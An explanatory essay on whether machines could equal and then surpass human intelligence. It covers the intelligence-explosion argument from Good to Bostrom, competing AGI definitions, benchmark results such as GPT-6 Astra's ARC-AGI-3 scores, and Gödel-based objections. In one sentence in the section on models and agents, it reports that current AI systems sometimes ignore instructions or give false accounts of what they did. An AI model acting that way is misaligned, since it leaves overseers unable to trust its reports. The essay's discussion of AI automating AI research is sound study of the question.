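# Could machine intelligence exceed human intelligence, and would equalling it lead there?

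## The question and where it came from

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far better than the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the early 1950s about whether anyone could build such a system and how it might come about. In most versions of the story, engineers build a machine that matches human intelligence and set it, or many copies of it, to work on designing machines. It produces better designs than people could, the new machines design better ones again, and human intelligence falls behind. The British statistician I. J. Good gave this process its usual name, the "intelligence explosion".

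### Three claims

The story contains three claims that people often run together:

- Machines could exceed human intelligence.
- Machines equal to humans would lead to machines that exceed them.
- The step from equal to superior would happen quickly.

Machines might be able to exceed human intelligence even if equalling it would not lead there. Suppose a laboratory trains a machine to imitate records of professionals at work, and the machine does scientific and engineering work as well as a competent professional. Suppose also that a quite different design, which nobody has thought of, would outdo any human. The laboratory's machine need not find that design. It thinks about as well as the people it imitates, and they have looked for a better design for decades without success, so it may look for decades more with the same result.

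In the same case with one detail changed, the machine does find the better design. Testing each version means building a new kind of computer, which takes ten years. The first four versions fail and the fifth works, so the equal machine leads to a superior one after fifty years.

The claim that machines as intelligent as humans would lead to more intelligent ones is also conditional, so someone can accept it and still doubt that anyone will ever build a machine as intelligent as a human.

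### From Turing to Bostrom

Alan Turing, the mathematician and computing pioneer, raised the possibility of machines exceeding human intelligence in 1951. If a machine can think, he said, "it might think more intelligently than we do". He added, as quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), that even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, they ought to feel greatly humbled as a species. At about the same time, Turing (1951) gave a talk titled *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme produced in Manchester. In the remark that Wilks quotes, Turing does not explain how the more intelligent machine would arise.

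Good, who had worked under Turing as a wartime code-breaker, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design even better machines. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. He guessed that it would contain a very large artificial neural network and learn partly by positive and negative reinforcement, which describes today's systems fairly well. He was wrong about the date, and about the idea that miniature radio transmitters might connect the parts of the network.

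Good's mechanism starts from a machine already far above human level. He wrote very little about whether a machine that merely equalled humans would get that far. The British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television in 1962 that a machine only as clever as a person would be pointless, because people can produce new human brains far more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine with ordinary human abilities would be uneconomical, but replied that if engineers could build one, it seemed "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He did not explain where the figure came from.

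In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, there is "little doubt" that they can construct more intelligent beings shortly thereafter. He popularised the word "singularity" for the point at which superhuman intelligence takes over progress and human forecasts stop being useful. He also listed routes to superhuman intelligence besides AI: large computer networks might "wake up", people might merge closely with their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. None of these routes requires a machine that equals a person, so human intelligence could still be exceeded even if building such a machine led no further. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed that it might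 never come, for example if single neurons turned out to do far more computing than most researchers believed and hardware stopped improving before it caught up.

Academic philosophers mostly ignored the subject until David Chalmers set out the argument as premises and a conclusion in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for machines far beyond that. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI+ will follow soon after, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. He set aside whether a machine has a conscious mind. He treated intelligence as a matter of behaviour for this argument, and argued that a system with superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it has any experiences. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) agree, pointing out that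 a chess program pursues its goal effectively without being conscious.

Because Chalmers numbered his premises, a critic has to say which one is false, and his critics chose different ones. Awret (2012) surveys their objections in *Introduction*, the opening piece of a special journal issue on Chalmers's article. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield argued that the brain is non-computational and that no one would be able to emulate it. The prospect of emulation is one of the main reasons for expecting a machine to equal human intelligence. The AI researcher Drew McDermott doubted that the methods that produce such a machine could be extended to produce a better one. Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher, argued that extra intelligence might bring diminishing returns in the ability to design machines. Answering one of these objections does not answer the others.

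In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) brought the question to a much wider public. He compared progress in AI to a train line on which human-level intelligence is one stop: "The train might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station." He observed that the founders of AI research believed human-level machines were close, but that most never considered what would come after them. The book is about the dangers of that next stage.

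His book also reports surveys that asked several groups of experts how long the step from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence would take. Taken together, the respondents thought that superintelligence would probably follow, but probably not quickly. They gave a 75% chance that the step would take no more than thirty years and a 10% chance that it would take no more than two. Bostrom himself expected a faster transition, and he warned that the samples were small and the opinions unreliable.

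Whether those respondents believed in a "quick" transition depends on what the word means, and writers in this tradition mean different things by it. Chalmers stipulated that "soon after" meant within decades, so a twenty-five-year gap between AI and AI+ would bear out his premise. Vinge wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or even a day or two, after the singularity arrived. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines the explosion as AI speeding up AI progress so much that advances which would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. A person could reasonably accept Chalmers's version and reject the other two.

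Good's forecast did not come true by the date he gave. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021, but he had disowned the estimate by the time Chalmers wrote. Bostrom noted that since the 1940s forecasters had kept placing human-level machines about twenty years ahead. This record is a good reason to distrust confident dates for the first machine to equal human intelligence, but it has little bearing on what such a machine would lead to.

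### Models, compute and agents

Good and Vinge wrote about "machines" in general, but today the machine is usually a trained model, a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which computers set during training. They run the model on a vast quantity of examples and practice problems, score its outputs, and adjust the numbers a little each time to improve the scores. One training run for a leading model can take three months or more.

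Once training ends, the company that owns the model can use it, which engineers call running the model, or inference. Running a model ordinarily doesn't change its numbers, and a company with enough hardware can run many copies at once. Because a running model seldom rewrites itself, "a machine that improves itself" usually means in practice a model that helps train a later model, or helps train itself further.

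Compute means computing hardware and, by extension, the amount of calculation it performs. An AI company needs compute to train models, to run them, and to test which training methods work. Chips in use for one of these jobs are not available for the others.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, which lets researchers compare models with each other and sometimes with people. It might consist of a few hundred mathematics problems or faults in real software. A high score shows that a model can do those tasks under those conditions. Chan and colleagues point out that success on benchmarks does not always lead to greater productivity at work.

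An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programmer's workspace, to work towards a goal over many steps, whereas a chatbot answers a question and then waits for the next. An agent given a faulty program can read the files, change a line, run the program, read the error message and try again, for minutes or hours, without a person directing each step.

AI research is the kind of work agents can do. A researcher has an idea for a better training method, writes the code, runs a small experiment, reads the results and decides whether the idea deserves a larger trial. Nearly all of this happens on a computer, and much of it has a clear measure of success, such as whether the new method reaches the same score with less compute. In one early demonstration, an automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop attached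 to a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops have a lower bar than the conferences that host them, so the result shows that a machine can carry out the whole process but is only weak evidence of how good its research is.

Good's machine that designs machines was hypothetical in 1965. By late 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. They also report that AI systems have produced better solutions than human experts to one research problem in AI safety, and that in some situations the systems predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will succeed. But GPT-6, an OpenAI model, fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced staff can complete in hours or days, and current systems sometimes ignore instructions or give false accounts of what they have done. Much of this evidence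 comes from the AI companies, and three of the paper's authors hold posts at OpenAI or its rival Anthropic, so outsiders can check only part of it. Even so, AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors, though they do not equal the people they work with. The companies and the governments that oversee them have to plan while researchers still disagree about what an equal machine would lead to.

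## What it would mean for a machine to equal human intelligence

People in the industry usually call a machine with human-level abilities "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), but they disagree about what would qualify. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. A machine can equal humans in one sense and fall well short of them in another, so nobody can check such a claim until the speaker specifies which humans the machine equals, at which tasks, at what cost and speed, and with what help.

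### Four missing details

Most adults play chess badly, so a program that equals the median adult at chess is a poor player. Which humans a machine is compared with matters just as much for intelligence in general. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions that differ widely in the comparison they make. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's, while another definition requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. A still higher standard is humanity as a whole, which can do things no individual could, such as running a chip industry. The choice affects the old argument about machines that design machines, because large teams of experts design AI systems, and a machine that equalled only the median adult would be little use to them.

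Most definitions cover cognitive tasks and leave out physical ones such as plumbing. Some researchers think that even a complete list of human cognitive tasks is a strange standard for general intelligence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and his co-authors argue that evolution made human intelligence highly specialised and that people cannot see their own blind spots. In an example reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, they say the world's best chess player is good at chess only compared with other humans. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has answered similar arguments by calling brains "extremely general". The two sides can still agree on what equality requires, because a machine could match people at the things people do whether or not human intelligence is general.

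A definition of equal intelligence must also specify cost and speed. If a machine answers an engineering question as well as an engineer does but uses a million dollars' worth of computing, it equals the engineer only in the quality of the answer, and no firm would use it for ordinary work. If it gives the same answer in a minute when the engineer needs a week, it is better than the engineer for most purposes.

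People do most intellectual work with help from colleagues and tools such as calculators. A model also works inside other software, which engineers call a harness, that gives it its task, carries out its actions and controls how much of the earlier work remains available to it. The same model can score very differently in two harnesses, as Astra later did.

### Five definitions

Turing proposed the oldest test in 1950. In his imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, then says which is the person. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell. The judge can set almost any intellectual task, such as writing a sonnet or choosing a chess move, but the comparison is with an ordinary person. A machine that multiplied ten-digit numbers instantly would reveal itself as a machine, so to pass it must hide any ability that people lack. In March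 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the real people, as Erika Johnson reports for the university.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that did not mention humans at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they treated intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that into a formula:

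Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action from everything the agent has seen so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. After each action it returns an observation and a reward. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, with the total reward in each limited to 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
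- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. Simple environments have short programs.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is therefore a weight that halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.
- Υ(π), the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

A machine would equal a person if their totals were the same. Nobody can work out either total, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a given job. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test. Legg and Hutter justified the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification, though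 it welcomes the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments. The program lengths also depend on the programming language, and changing the language can change how two agents rank.

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. He argued against measuring skill at a task, because a company can train a system on millions of examples to reach almost any level of skill at one game, and that skill is little evidence of how the system would cope with a different game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, builds tests based on this idea. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine that reached professional standard at everything but needed a thousand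 times more practice than people do would not meet this definition.

Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took nearly the opposite approach in 2023 and graded systems by what they can do. Their scheme, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, has six levels. Level 0 means no AI, and level 1 roughly matches an unskilled person. Level 2 starts at the median of skilled adults, level 3 at the 90th percentile and level 4 at the 99th, while a level 5 system outperforms everyone. "Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so a system that translates Korean is compared with people who speak Korean. Each level has a narrow version, for one task or a few, and a general version, for most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Critics quoted in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) object that generality is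 a matter of degree and propose five levels of it.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on human ability tests, and adapts the tests to machines. Each ability contributes up to 10% of a system's score, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

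| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

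Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. A model's parameters are fixed after training, so it does not learn from a day's work as an employee would. GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's best model, and newer ones would presumably score higher. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. A system with no lasting memory could still score 90%, but people working with it would find it less humanlike than that score suggests.

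### One machine, five verdicts

Suppose a company builds an office assistant, Quill, with the following capability profile:

- In five-minute typed conversations, judges pick Quill as the human half the time.
- At most cognitive work, from drafting contracts to fixing software, it does better than 90% of people with the relevant skill.
- It understands pictures about half as well as an educated adult, and it sometimes invents facts.
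- It can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but needs three times as many moves as a typical person.
- It remembers nothing from one conversation to the next.

Quill passes at least the short version of Turing's test. A judge who came back a week later and asked about the first conversation would realize it was a machine.

Nobody can calculate Quill's universal intelligence, but a simplified example shows how the sum works. Suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs are 8, 10 and 12 bits long. Every two extra bits cut the weight to a quarter, so the weights are in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1. Quill collects 0.95 of the reward in the simplest environment, 0.4 in the next and 0.1 in the most complicated, while a person collects 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Quill's total is 15.2 + 1.6 + 0.1 = 16.9, and the person's is 12.8 + 2.8 + 0.6 = 16.2. Quill scores higher even though the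 person does better in two of the three environments. With equal weights, the person would score higher, by 2.1 to 1.45.

Quill falls short by Chollet's measure, since it needs three times the experience to learn the same thing. It is a general system at level 3 on Morris and colleagues' scale, well above the median skilled adult, provided the graders accept learning within a single conversation as learning a new skill. Suppose that on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale it gets full marks in seven areas, half marks for vision and for retrieving memories, and no marks for storing them. Its total is then 80%, so it isn't an AGI on that scale.

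An employer who wants contracts drafted this afternoon can reasonably use the levels and ignore the rest. Someone who wants to know whether Quill could do a scientist's job should also worry about the other two failures, because a research project can last months and much of the work is learning from experiments that went wrong.

### Do language models already qualify?

Four academics from philosophy, linguistics and data science argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, have already reached human-level intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). They informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They think it unfair to require a machine to know everything or do every task, since no individual person can. They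 also point out that people judge each other's intelligence from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head, and propose judging machines the same way.

As Johnson describes it, they then sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is the standard of the Turing test. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think leading models have reached the lower two tiers, and that it would be odd to require the third, since very few people ever reach it.

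Some replies concern what goes on inside the machine. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines a look-up table that lists a good reply to every possible typed message. The table would behave intelligently, but nobody would call it intelligent, so intelligence can't consist only of behaviour. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that engineers know LLMs work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, and that this explains their behaviour without mentioning understanding.

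Vannacci's argument seems too strong. If neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of neurons, people would still be intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts text also doesn't explain why it gets a particular proof right. Maudlin's argument is better, but it bears only on whether a machine should be called "intelligent". A look-up table that contained designs for better computer chips would still give its owner better chips. Anyone who wants to know what a machine equal to humans would lead to can therefore set the objection aside, as Chalmers set aside consciousness.

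Objections about performance are harder to dismiss. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that high benchmark scores are weak evidence of reliability elsewhere, partly because companies train their models on similar material. They cite an experiment in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to hedge or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. They also cite medical studies in which models kept getting the right answers with key information missing, but became unstable after small changes to the questions. Both results suggest that a model can equal people on a test but do worse at the job the test is meant to represent.

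Daniel Story, also writing at Daily Nous, found an inconsistency in the definition. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but they call it an anthropocentric bias when critics say that some human tasks need a body. They also dismiss the comparison with children, who need far fewer examples than LLMs do, by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess, where the rules stay the same, but the argument is less convincing for research, where the problems are new and nobody has ten years' worth of examples to offer.

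Chen and colleagues do show that LLMs meet the standard people use when they call another person intelligent. Nearly every adult meets that standard, but very few could design an AI system. The philosophical blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and colleagues' question more than their answer, because intelligence consists of many intertwined abilities and the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another.

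### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Quattrociocchi and colleagues doubted that current systems could cope reliably with new situations. Seven months after the *Nature* article, Astra produced some of the best evidence so far that one can. The test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games on a grid of coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols, and required each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set, so that remembering other games would be little help.

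The score compares the number of actions a player takes with the number people take. To set the human figure for each level, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median among those who completed it. The leading models available in March 2026 scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for two later models, 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

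In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness on the same unpublished games. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. In that harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to still use fewer actions than machines even after machines learned to finish the games.

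The choice of harness mattered more than the model's reasoning effort. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than its 62.7% at full effort in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

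OpenAI had complained about the official harness in late July, about five weeks before it released Astra. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When they changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI wants its models to score well, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed the same pattern.

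ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes, and that every company's model should face the same conditions. That is a good reason to use it for ranking models, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing them with people, because the human testers didn't forget their reasoning after every move. Even the lower score might be higher than a typical person's. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48%, presumably because many people failed to finish some levels, and the baseline includes only those who did finish. The estimate is for the public games, though, so it isn't directly comparable with Astra's 62.7%.

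Astra equalled people in how much experience of a game it needed, but it used far more energy to do so. Its run in the Standard harness cost $26,098. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, so the same money would have paid for about 2,000 human attempts. ARC Prize also calculated that the electricity a brain would use on one game would cost 0.067 cents, roughly 19,000 times less than the tester's fee. The action count does not measure money, energy or the amount of thinking between moves.

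ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra an AGI. It had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it wasn't changing its standard after the fact. Its definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, whereas these games have fixed rules and a definite end, which most human work lacks. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that such models can only repeat what they have seen.

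### Why exact equality may never occur

If engineers keep improving a system until it at least equals a skilled adult at every cognitive task, its abilities are unlikely to all reach that standard at the same time. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 4% in mathematics and GPT-5 at 10%, the maximum, but gave both models zero for storing long-term memories. If memory takes another few years to reach human level, mathematics will have had those years to improve beyond human level. Their scoring would not show that improvement because it caps each area at 10%. They say current systems are already narrower than educated people overall but "far smarter on some specific tasks".

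In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Brockman predicts that AGI will still be "jagged", but that even its weakest performance will be good enough for almost any intellectual task on a computer. If its weakest performance is at human level, it will exceed human level in everything else.

Computers already do arithmetic and search long documents much faster than people, so engineers would have to remove these abilities deliberately to make an exact equal. A machine that equalled a specialist in each field would also have broader expertise than any person, since it would know medicine, tax law and Korean grammar at a professional level. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, calls the human level "an arbitrary point" (Musser, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*). It would be a coincidence if dozens of separate abilities all stopped at that level.

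This argument depends on requiring a machine to equal people at every task. Under a looser standard, such as "most tasks", a machine could count as equal overall while being worse than people at some things and better at others. A machine might also exceed people only modestly. If it learned mainly by imitating human work, it might end up close to human level in many fields, because it had no better examples to copy, and exceed people mostly in speed and breadth.

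A machine that matched humans at everything would not have to be a superintelligence. It could be superhuman at arithmetic and recall but only equal to a good researcher at choosing which experiment to run. If that ability came last, the machine would be about as good as people at designing AI systems when it first matched them at everything. A machine might also become better than any human at designing AI while it still misread photographs and could not recall the previous day's conversations. It would then have the one ability that Good's argument requires without having equalled human intelligence.

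## Whether anything could be more intelligent than a human

Something more intelligent than any human might be possible even if nobody ever builds it, just as powered flight was possible in the year 1000, when nobody had an engine. A company or an earlier machine might build it, or natural selection might produce it in another species. Anyone who denies this possibility has to hold that humans are already at or very near the limit of what any mind can do. Chalmers mentions this view as one way to resist his argument, but sees little reason to believe it.

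### What holds a human brain back

An adult's brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, around a fifth of the energy the body uses at rest. A larger brain would have needed more food, which early humans often lacked, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Biologists disagree about which of these limits mattered more. Nerve cells rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, and the fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second. Brains in the human line roughly tripled in size over the last three million years, which is a short time for evolution. Natural selection favoured abilities that helped people survive and raise children, and the ability to prove theorems seldom did.

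None of these limits applies to a machine, which can fill a warehouse, draw as much power as its owner will pay for, and send signals at a large fraction of the speed of light. The limits on brains come from anatomy, diet and history, so it would be a strange coincidence if they stopped human brains exactly where no better thinking was possible. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers adds that evolution is unlikely to have come close to exhausting the vast range of possible computing systems. Even McDermott, who rejects much of Chalmers's argument, agrees that it would be surprising if the least intelligence needed for civilization were also the most intelligence possible. Humans are the only species on Earth to have built a civilization, so they may not be far above that minimum.

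This is good evidence that human intelligence isn't the maximum, but it doesn't prove that removing the limits would help. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's, yet elephants are less intelligent than people. Extra tissue or hardware has to be organised in the right way, and nobody knows in much detail what that way is. Chalmers thinks the brain's architecture may impose limits, so that drugs, surgery or genetic changes could improve a brain only so far. Human intelligence might also be a local maximum, where every small change to the human brain makes it worse and any better mind is built quite differently. In that case better minds would be hard to find but still possible.

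### Differences among people, and single tasks

If intelligence had a ceiling just above the average person's level, many people would reach it, and nobody could tell the most able apart. This doesn't happen in mathematics, at least. A few mathematicians solve problems their colleagues can't, and even those few differ in ability. IQ scores are weaker evidence, because test designers scale them to fit a bell curve, which could hide any bunching at the top.

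Average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect. The economist Robin Hanson cited it in his reply to Chalmers as a way intelligence grows without AI. Chalmers calculated that it might add 90 points in 300 years, which would bring the average person to about the level of today's most intelligent people or a little beyond. Nobody knows whether the trend could last that long, or how much of it reflects intelligence rather than practice with the kind of puzzle used in tests.

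A simpler argument combines existing talents. Any ability that some person has had is certainly possible. A mind with the best memory champion's recall, the best mathematician's insight, the best composer's ear, and the best human level of every other talent would be more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, even if it didn't surpass the best human at any single thing. These talents may compete for the same brain tissue or years of practice, which would explain why nobody has them all, but a machine with more room and more time might not face the same trade-off.

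If a whole research community counts as one entity, something more intelligent than any single person already exists. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, grants that an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but he doubts that this effect continues without limit. He also sees no clear link between how many people make a decision and how intelligent it is. For example, a thousand average chess players voting on each move don't play as well as a world champion.

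Machines already outperform every human at some individual tasks, including chess and arithmetic, so human performance at those tasks was never the maximum possible. But such a machine may be unable to do anything else, as Hutter says of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. These results don't show whether a machine could be much better than people at choosing a research problem or noticing that a whole approach is mistaken.

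### Gödel's theorem

Some philosophers and mathematicians have argued that a machine, however large or fast, could never match a human mind. The best-known version of this argument relies on a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a list of starting assumptions and rules for deriving further statements. The rules are so exact that a clerk could apply them without understanding what the statements meant.

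A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to construct, in any consistent formal system that can handle simple arithmetic, a statement that amounts to "this statement cannot be proved in this system". A proof of the statement would contradict it, so a consistent system can't prove it. The statement is therefore true.

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas applied Gödel's incompleteness theorem to computers. A computer follows definite rules, so a person could write out its operations as a formal system. If the machine is consistent, there is a truth of arithmetic that it cannot prove but that a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can recognize. An engineer can add that truth to the machine's assumptions, but the result is a different machine with a missing truth of its own. The engineer can even install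 a routine that keeps adding such truths forever, but Lucas replies that the routine is also a rule, so there is still a truth the enlarged machine cannot prove. He concludes that no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* describes several objections to the argument. Gödel's statement is certain to be true only if the system is consistent. So to use his argument against the claim that his own mind is a certain formal system, Lucas has to know that his mind is consistent. Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Lucas answered that people are inconsistent only by mistake and correct themselves when they notice. That seems true, but a machine can also make mistakes and correct them.

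The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that a formal system as capable as a human mind might be too complicated for any human to construct its Gödel statement. Lucas thought he could get help from other mathematicians and from computers. Another critic, C. H. Whiteley, offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which everyone except Lucas can assert without contradiction. Nobody would conclude that Lucas was less intelligent than everyone else, so a similar limit in a machine doesn't seem to matter much.

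The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and again in 1994. *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* sets out his later version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's powers of reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F with the added assumption that she is F.
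3. She therefore knows that the Gödel statement of F′ is true.
4. Gödel's theorem shows that F′ cannot prove that statement, so F does not capture her reasoning after all.

The second step is the doubtful one. Mathematicians have good reason to trust their reasoning, but they sometimes publish proofs that turn out to be wrong, so they don't know that it is perfectly sound.

Even if Lucas were right, his conclusion would not rule out a superintelligence. He asks whether minds and machines are the same, and accepts that a machine might do better than a person in nearly all respects. He writes that "In some respect machines are undoubtedly superior to human minds", and admits that the question they can't answer is trivial. A machine that outdid every scientist and engineer but could not establish its own Gödel statement would be consistent with his argument and would meet the usual definition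 of superintelligence.

Penrose also argues that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers replies that if brains use such processes, engineers might use them in machines. A machine more intelligent than a human need not be the kind of computer that exists today.

### Higher classes of machine and complex systems

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher who replied to Chalmers's article, used the theory of computation differently. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any calculation an ordinary computer can. Mathematicians have also defined a higher class of imaginary machines, which can solve problems that no Turing machine can. According to Chalmers's summary, Bringsjord holds that a machine of the lower class can never create one of the higher class, so ordinary AI can never lead to AI++. Bringsjord adds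 that humans belong to the higher class, so ordinary AI can't even equal them.

Chalmers answers that intelligence doesn't depend on computational class. If human brains are computationally no more powerful than Turing machines, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the same class, yet they differ enormously in intelligence. Nothing suggests that Einstein was near the upper limit of intelligence for that class, so a machine could be far more intelligent than a human without leaving it.

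He also doubts the claim about creation. The mathematics covers a machine limited to its own resources and to digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can imitate, a computer that controlled a laboratory might learn to assemble a device that used them. Bringsjord has argued elsewhere that humans belong to the higher class, and his evidence is another argument from Gödel. If that argument were correct, people would be natural objects with higher-class abilities, and it is unclear why an artificial object could not have them too.

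In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that no computer will equal human intelligence, let alone exceed it. Their reasons are that human intelligence is an ability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically well enough to make it work inside a computer.

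Probably no one could predict a particular person's thoughts by simulation, because tiny errors in the starting measurements would soon grow. But a machine doesn't have to predict anyone's thoughts to be intelligent. A weather simulation can't forecast the weather on a given day next year, but it can produce a realistic year of weather. Similarly, a simulated brain could drift from the original and still think as well.

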